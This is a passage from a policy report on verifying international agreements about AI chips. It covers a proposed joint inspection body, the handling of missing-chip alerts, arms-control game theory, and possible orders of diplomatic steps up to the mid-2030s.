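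The old division between summaries and full recordings could help here, as in the proposed network gateway that would send out only fingerprints unless inspectors asked for more. But under the test-ban treaty, any member that doubts the data centre's analysis can have its own experts repeat it from the raw data. States that could not see the raw data from chips would lose that safeguard and would have to trust the equipment and software that examined it.

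## Running a joint verification body

A joint organization could examine chip data that rival states would not show each other. The most detailed plan for one is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI. A technical body would do the daily work, and a council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it.

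### An ordinary week

Much of the work would be record-keeping. Aarne and Petrie propose registering data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines as well as chips, since a state could use any of them to build a hidden stock of chips. Under MIRI's draft, the register would include every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would update its entries at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The technical body would have to approve each move, and its inspectors could watch it.

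The body would count a broken chip as working until it had certified the chip's destruction. Otherwise an owner could hide a working chip by calling it broken.

Chips would send attestations automatically. Suppose that 20 million chips, close to Epoch AI's count of frontier AI chips, each report once a day, and one in 10,000 fails to report because of a repair or a network fault. The body would receive 2,000 harmless alerts a day. Software would have to group them by rack and building, and close most of them once the chips resumed reporting.

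Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to check that the registered owner still had each chip, that nobody had tampered with it, and that the building contained no unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could log when they were switched off, so that owners would have to explain the gaps.

Repairs could require many inspectors. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector might have to be present whenever a technician opened a verified enclosure. They call for research on how much this would slow data centres.

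At first, a new body could rely more on visits and less on attestations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if states let them in.

### A silent rack, from alert to finding

Suppose a rack of 72 chips, each as powerful as an H100, stops responding at a private data centre. The time limits in this example (36 hours, five days and 24 hours) come from MIRI's draft, and the other details are invented.

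1. On day 0, all 72 chips miss their daily report. The body's servers try again for an hour. Staff find no notice of a move or repair, so they alert the host state's national authority, which contacts the owner.
2. On day 1, within the 36-hour limit, the state acknowledges the alert. The owner says that a cooling leak forced it to switch off the rack.
3. On day 5, the state's explanation is due. The owner supplies repair records and says that 64 chips are running again and eight are at a repair depot. New attestations confirm the 64.
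4. On day 6, the depot can find only six chips. The body calls for an inspection, and the state has 24 hours to grant access.
5. On day 7, inspectors check the rack, the depot, the camera recordings and the chips' power logs. Two chips are still missing.
6. On day 10, the body sends a draft finding to the state and the owner, who have a week to reply. The owner produces a courier's receipt for all eight chips.
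7. On day 20, the body issues its finding, with the owner's reply attached. Two chips are missing, the owner broke the rule on giving notice, and there is no evidence that it diverted them. The body cancels both chips' certificates in case someone extracts their keys.

MIRI's draft gives the right of reply to the state, not the company. A government might rather blame a company than defend it, so the company should also be able to respond directly.

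The deadlines would be reasonable for one rack. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. The 72 chips would need more than five months. But 5,000 chips would need less than two and a half days, so they could exceed the limit before the state's explanation was due. The time allowed should therefore depend on how many chips are out of contact. For some sealed enclosures, Harack and colleagues suggest an automatic reinspection after a set number of seconds without contact, which would suit a large cluster much better than a single server.

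Two missing chips can't train a powerful model, but small losses add up. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government arranges for chips to disappear and claims not to know where they went. If a state with five million chips lost 0.1% of them each year, it could hide 5,000 chips a year. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but is unsure whether they could find those with 1,000.

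The body would therefore need to track each state's total chip losses as well as individual cases. A state can believably claim that missing chips were lost innocently only if such losses are common, so better tracking of ordinary shipments would also make cheating harder by reducing them. If chips needed licences to operate, the issuer could also refuse to renew the licences of missing chips.

### Distributing data or passing judgment

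The main design choice is whether the body only collects and distributes evidence, as the test-ban organization does, or also decides who has broken the agreement.

| | Each state judges | The body judges |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A state can act as soon as it has the data, but others may disagree | One answer, after an inspection, a reply and perhaps a vote |
| False accusations | Any state can make one, on its own authority | Probably fewer, but a wrong verdict does more damage |
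| Commercial secrecy | Analysts in every member state see the data | Only the body's staff see it, and members have to trust them |

False accusations could outnumber correct ones because real violations would be rare. Suppose the body investigates 2,000 suspicious silences a year, and two are real diversions. If its investigations catch 95% of diversions and wrongly flag 1% of innocent cases, they will produce about 20 false accusations a year and about two correct ones. A second, equally accurate and independent check would reduce the false accusations to about one every five years and still catch 90% of diversions. States that acted on the first result would respond a few days sooner but would be wrong most of the time.

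This is a good reason to let the body establish the facts, such as how many chips are missing and whether anyone has broken a seal. States would still decide whether those facts amount to a breach, a political decision they are unlikely to give up, but they would find it harder to invent the evidence.

MIRI's draft combines the two models. The council can rule that a state has violated the agreement. The United States and China also run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered. Companies would have to accept that both governments could see whatever inspectors learned about them.

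The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would reveal less. It would be in a neutral country. The inspected state would send it encrypted records, the inspecting state would send it tests, and only the results would leave the centre. Either side could wipe the machines if it feared an attack, and with several such centres in different countries, no single host could threaten to close the system. But building such a centre would require solving security problems that have no publicly known robust solution.

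They also distinguish direct verification from an indirect form, in which an international organization checks whether each country's own regulator is doing its job. Civil aviation and shipping have similar arrangements. In another version, states send experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules on money laundering. Inspected states would probably prefer the indirect form because it protects their secrets, while inspecting states would want the more reliable evidence from direct checks. Indirect checks alone look too weak between rivals, because a cheating government could also control its regulator.

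### Votes, money and staff

Under MIRI's draft, every new decision by the council would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director-general could make urgent changes to the training limit or the size of a covered cluster, but these would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Other states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could adopt changes.

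The draft's serious flaw is that it also requires consensus for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. The United States or China could therefore block any such inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would work badly with two members but would become useful if the council grew, which the draft allows.

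The body would need access to Taiwan's chip factories, but China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The council's members would pay for the body, in shares they set themselves. With two members, either could cripple the body by withholding its share. An annual fee on registered chips would be steadier. At $10 a chip, 20 million chips would bring in $200 million a year, and the income would grow with the number of chips to track. Owners would presumably object, and the fee would give them another reason to hide chips.

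Staff would need to understand AI data centres without being loyal to the companies or governments they inspected. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies together have only about 5,000 technical staff, so many good candidates would have worked for a company on the register. The draft would require both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state being inspected to approve the team. Either state could use this power to keep out suspected spies, but also to reject the most capable inspectors. Agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance would help.

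In an exceptional dispute, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors see the secret material and then isolate them from most of society for a time. Few people would want the job, but this procedure might save an agreement when automated tests could not settle the dispute.

### Access to domestic data centres

Most inspections would take place at private companies' sites. MIRI's draft would require continuous checks at every declared cluster, through inspectors, cameras, power measurements or features in the chips. Each state would have to pass laws requiring companies to cooperate, as the United States did for chemical plants in 1998.

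The 24-hour limit for a challenge inspection would give a cheat time to move a few servers, so officials could watch the site during that period and search people and vehicles as they left. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which protects owners from harassment but forces the council to choose its cases carefully.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to verify. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors there, though MIRI recognizes that other states might see this as unfair. The risk is that a government would move secret training to these sites because their checks are the lightest.

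In a more speculative proposal from Harack and colleagues, both sides would inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, seal it, and let its owner take it to a secret location. The data centre would keep sending evidence about its computations without revealing where it was. The owner would have to return it for repairs. The other side might still locate it, for example by causing a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors recorded it.

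### Responding to a breach

The council in MIRI's draft could respond to a violation by ordering more monitoring, making a state give up chips or calling for sanctions. If a state or group appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, and the state that took one would have to explain the action's purpose publicly and say what would end it.

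The council would review such an attack, but if the United States or China carried it out, that country could veto any criticism. A body that mainly tracked chips would do better to leave force out of its rules. States would keep whatever right of self-defence international law gives them, and a disputed count of missing chips could not serve as permission to attack.

To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. That would discourage states from joining to build up their stock and then leaving, but a major power might refuse to sign on those terms.

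### How much political will each proposal needs

| | MIRI's draft | Aarne and Petrie | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | A council led by the United States and China, with a technical body | An international body that sets standards, oversees production and keeps a registry | No position on whether states need one |
| Who judges | The council, with separate assessments by the two powers | Mainly states, in an agreement based on verification | The inspecting state or an international institution |
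| Political will | Leaders accept that superintelligence could kill everyone | Major governments see some AI as comparable to nuclear technology in power and danger | States invest seriously for several years but may still distrust each other |

MIRI says that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. The proposal from Harack and colleagues requires less agreement about the danger than MIRI's does. They deliberately assume difficult technical conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and states use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Even so, they think states could verify compliance with rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort, though states would still have to decide to make that effort.

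In late 2026, officials showed interest in AI oversight but stopped well short of a joint inspectorate. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A week later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

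Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. The government is prioritising this agreement over a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

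Safety checks on AI models would not require counting chips. Incident reporting is closer to a joint body's work, because someone has to receive the reports, compare them and ask questions. Krasodomski (2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both countries belong to the G20, but it has no inspectors and cannot bind its members.

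### Preventing abuse of power

Governments could use a joint body's register to spy on companies, choose military targets or put pressure on smaller countries. Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling computation could be abused in many ways, and they propose several safeguards:

- States would limit the system to genuine threats to international security, and could write that limit into their laws or constitutions.
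- Rules that chips enforce would apply only to specialized AI chips, not to people's phones and personal computers.
- Owners would always know what they were being asked to prove, and could refuse an illegal request.

They argue that an agreement based only on verification would add little to governments' existing surveillance powers. That seems too optimistic, since few governments have a complete list of AI chips in other countries. The right to refuse is also weaker than it sounds if refusing leads to an inspection or sanctions.

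Their better argument is that governments that believed AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology would monitor it anyway, and that a shared system could be more private and open than separate national ones. This supports having a joint body, but not giving it more data or power than its job requires.

MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum. These protections should clearly cover the verification body's staff if they report that a government is misusing the body's data.

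The two council members could still agree to use the system against a third country, which would have no vote. Adding members would make this harder, but each new member with a veto would also make it harder for the council to act on a real violation.

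## Choosing the order of the steps

The United States is starting with a national mandate, largely because it can do that alone. A government that wanted a mutual regime could take the steps in at least four orders:

1. One country writes a national mandate, its allies copy it, the rival joins later, and the parties share the keys last.
2. Engineers from several countries publish an open specification, while each government writes its own mandate around it.
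3. The United States offers China chips in exchange for verification now, while China still wants them.
4. Each side lets the other check a few data centres before anyone writes a general rule.

The choice depends partly on how much each side can safely reveal, and on whether a state would gain by breaking an agreement after joining it.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely sign arms control agreements because inspectors with enough access to prove compliance would also learn things that could help their own country attack. Arms races cost both sides money, so both should prefer an agreement that avoids one. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely sign, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

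In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. If m is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to cheat in a given period, a deal needs:

lowest m that deters cheating ≤ m ≤ highest m that is safe for the monitored state

Above the upper limit, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection and the monitored state can safely allow 70%. The two sides can then agree on inspections that give a chance between 60% and 70%. If the inspectors would also see secret military equipment, the safe level might fall to 40%, and no amount of inspection would both deter cheating and keep the monitored state safe.

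Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to deter cheating, so states can make a deal without opening any sites to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* follows this approach in its clause on national monitoring, which is borrowed from a 1972 missile defence treaty.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. An online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to cases where both states can arm, as in a mutual regime, and the main results still hold.

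The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles are the most useful historical case for chips. Satellites could not reliably track the missiles because their launchers were mobile. From 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. In a second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. This led to the INF Treaty.

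The new inspection plan was only part of the explanation. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

Iraq shows how badly this can go. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

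AI chips look hard to verify because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and Coe and Vaynman expect checks to be most intrusive where a military capability closely resembles a civilian one. But they expect inspections to be less risky at sites that belong to civilian companies and have no security role, as is the case for many AI data centres. The steps should therefore start with those sites and with equipment that reveals little, and leave military sites until last.

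### When breaking an agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie model a later danger, that a state joins an agreement and then secretly breaks it. Two equally placed states each choose whether to comply, and both race once one discovers a violation. As in the simplified version in the discussion of shared keys, complying is worth 1 to each state, losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and winning a race that avoids catastrophe is worth U.

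If r is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first state to cheat would win a race that didn't, the agreement is stable when:

U × (1 − r) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than about a 74% chance of winning. They think fast detection could plausibly keep the chance below that.

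The 10% is an assumption, not a threshold that the model produces. It draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they are considering a race without coordination and also count lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. The model depends on the risk that governments believe in, which may be much lower than the researchers' estimate.

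The table shows how large the risk would have to be to make cheating unattractive.

| Chance that the first to cheat wins | Risk needed if winning is worth 1.5 | Risk needed if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | None | 9% |
| 65% | None | 23% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

The last row corrects a slip in the report by Aarne and Petrie. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the cheater's chances, if the risk exceeds 1 ÷ U, where U is the value of winning. But their inequality gives a cutoff of 1 − (1 ÷ U). If U is 1.5, the cutoff is 33%, not 67%.

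The result is sensitive to the payoffs. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, but they expect their basic conclusions to hold. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 70% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.95 in their model, which is less than complying. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would be worth 1.03, and a state would do better to cheat. The model also assumes that the agreement removes the risk of catastrophe completely, so it may overstate the value of complying.

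**Verifying compared with enforcing.** The model gives a rough estimate of how much an agreement would weaken if enforced rules failed on one side only. Under verification alone, a quick response keeps the cheater's chance of winning fairly close to 50%. If one-sided failure raised that chance to 90%, the agreement would need a 26% risk of catastrophe to hold, even if winning were worth only 1.5.

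Verification-only agreements have a different weakness. Both sides still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, an extremely fast and dangerous race could start. In the model, that danger makes cheating less attractive and the agreement more stable, but it would also make the outcome worse if someone cheated anyway.

The model is less informative about how states would reach an agreement. A state that is ahead has more reason to stay out. If it has an 80% chance of winning, values winning at 1.5 and sees a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for an equal agreement. It would join only if the other side offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The United States might therefore want something from China in an early bargain beyond checks on the chips it sells.

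### Starting with a national mandate

This order has the most political support. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three chip bills with bipartisan support by July.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for bringing in allies before China. Antagonism between the US and China, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage would make it hard to include China in an international AI agency. An agency of American allies is more likely, and existing controls on chips could encourage them to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer places, so a verification system needs to involve fewer governments.

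The United States would keep its leverage longer than in an early bargain, though that leverage shrinks as China's own chips improve. If the allies refused to follow, or China never joined, there would still be a system for catching smugglers. The main drawback is that China would join after others had chosen the rules, the tests and perhaps the permanent keys.

### Starting with an open specification

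*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) supports this order, though it doesn't propose a sequence itself. It calls for the flexHEG design to be fully open-source, so that every party can confirm that it works as claimed, and suggests requiring a quorum of parties to approve each update. The chip would check compliance itself instead of sending details of its work to a foreign regulator. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state could then safely accept more checking. Ammann helped write the flexHEG reports, so she is defending her own proposal.

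Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also want chips to block forbidden computations, because penalties imposed after a catastrophe could come too late. That is a reasonable goal, but starting with it would slow the specification down and raise the problem of one-sided failure before the states had any experience of working together. A first version that covered only reporting would be quicker to agree on.

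Publishing a specification does not give away chips or reveal data centres, but it helps attackers and is irreversible. More seriously, the United States and China could both adopt the specification and still never let each other check a chip. Even then, chipmakers would at least have a better-tested design.

### Starting with a bargain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Companies could then earn more without defeating the purpose of the controls. Under Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have to send Congress, within 210 days, any recommendations for relaxing the rules on where exporters may send chips with security mechanisms.

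Politics is moving the other way. On December 3 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman 2026) quotes Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, as saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Faisal quotes Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as saying "Don't send chips to China". With both parties so hostile, a president could not credibly promise China years of chip deliveries.

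Failure would also do the most damage here. If the bargain collapsed after a few shipments, China would keep the chips and the United States would have used up some of its leverage. American officials would have learned something about how to check chips in China, but probably nothing about how American companies would react to Chinese inspectors.

### Starting with a small reciprocal trial

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and for attempts to defeat the equipment, so that the technology is already tested when states need it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase. A good argument for holding them much earlier is that the results could improve the rules.

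In one possible trial, each government finds two data centres that do no military work and whose owners volunteer. For three months, inspectors from the other country count the chips, install cameras and power sensors that both sides have examined, and check a declared training run. For the next six months, the hosts secretly stage violations, such as removing a chip or hiding training inside another job. They give a sealed list of the violations to a neutral referee, who compares it with the inspectors' findings at the end.

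If the inspectors caught all of 20 staged violations, the governments could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 86%. If they caught all of 60, the governments could be equally confident that it was above 95%. If the inspectors raised no false alarms in 300 daily checks of honest operation, the false alarm rate would probably be below 1% a day. These figures hold only if the cases are independent and real violations resemble the staged ones.

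The trial could also compare weekly and monthly checks. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can time their visits according to how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. Nobody can calculate an equivalent period for AI.

Governments would probably choose sites that are easy to check, and a good result would provide no evidence about hidden data centres. Each side would also learn how the other's checks work, which could help it evade them later. But the two countries would expose only four sites in total, neither would give up any chips, and both would keep the measurements if talks broke down.

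| First step | Speed | Leverage kept | Information exposed | What nobody can undo | What remains if the next step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National mandate | A rule in about a year, but years before China joins | Most of it at first | Foreign buyers' chip locations, to the United States | Permanent keys in chips already sold | A system for catching smugglers |
| Open specification | Fairly quick for reports, slow for enforcement | Nearly all | The design, including to attackers | Publication | Better-tested chips |
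| Early bargain | Quick sales if both governments agree, which looks unlikely | Less with each delivery | Mainly Chinese data centres | Delivered chips | Some experience of checks in China |
| Reciprocal trial | Results in under two years | Nearly all | Two sites in each country | What the inspectors learned | Measured error rates |

### An illustrative timeline

The dates below assume that Congress enacts Huizenga's text in December 2026, and that work on the trial and new hardware starts then too. Treaty talks start a year later. The final law may have different deadlines.

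| Date | Event | Basis for the date | What becomes hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | Little, though chipmakers may start work |
| September 2027 | Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | The rule's general approach |
| December 2027 | Commerce completes the rule and the trial begins | One year for the rule; about a year to prepare the US-Soviet test explosions of 1988 | Products and contracts that depend on the chosen checks |
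| June 2028 | The ban on Blackwell sales could end | At least 18 months | Nothing |
| September 2028 | The trial ends and the first allied rules take effect | Nine months for the trial; Japan took nine months to follow the 2022 American controls | What each side knows about the other's checks |
| December 2028 | Commerce completes its first review, and a version of flexHEG that fits existing chips could be ready | Two years for each | The research that Commerce chooses to support |
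| December 2029 | The treaty talks could succeed | Two years, as in the second round of missile talks | Limits and inspection rights |
| December 2029 to December 2030 | Chips designed after the final rule go on sale | Two to three years for a major hardware change, according to CSIS | Permanent keys, for as long as the chips run |
| Mid-2032 to December 2034 | New on-chip mechanisms are in wide use | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | The basic hardware design |

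The choice of keys has to be made earlier than the table might suggest, because any spare key slots must be in the final chip layout sent to the factory. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, so the first rule probably won't settle that choice. Chips on sale until about 2030 would have replaceable keys only if their makers chose to include them.

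The 2029 treaty date is optimistic. The missile talks took about seven years from the start of the first round, and at that pace an agreement on chips would come at the end of 2034. An agreement in 2029 would need inspectors and external devices, because the new on-chip mechanisms would not yet be common. Ansari warns that developing and spreading these mechanisms could take about as long as chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for governments to require them.

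A trial would also finish too late to influence the first American rule. Delaying the rule to wait for the results would give smugglers at least nine more months, which seems a poor trade. But the results would arrive in time for the December 2028 review, and engineers could work on an open specification throughout. The United States can therefore start with a national mandate without postponing the trial or the specification, as long as the first rule doesn't lock in keys that only one country controls.

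### Signs that a path is closing

Some signs would appear in public documents, and others would take longer to confirm.

- **National mandate.** Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put too much of a burden on American competitiveness and other export controls have not dealt with a large supply of uncovered foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would be strong evidence that American control of chip design no longer gave the country enough leverage.
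- **Allied rules.** If several allies approve different mechanisms and refuse to accept each other's tests by late 2028, chipmakers will start to build separate products for each market.
- **Open specification.** The July 2027 report to Congress might favour a format that only the chipmaker's own server can read. A bigger warning would be a new generation of chips from NVIDIA or Huawei without spare key slots, since those chips could stay in use for years.
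- **Early bargain.** Congress could extend the Blackwell ban beyond June 2028 without an exception for verified chips. On the Chinese side, the price of an imported H200 server is worth watching. If it fell close to the price of a domestic server with similar performance, American chips would have lost most of their value as an offer.
- **Reciprocal trial.** Either government could ban companies from sharing data centre measurements with foreigners, as Russia did with seismic recordings in 2020. Moving the largest civilian AI projects to military sites would be worse, because even a friendly government would then hesitate to let inspectors in.
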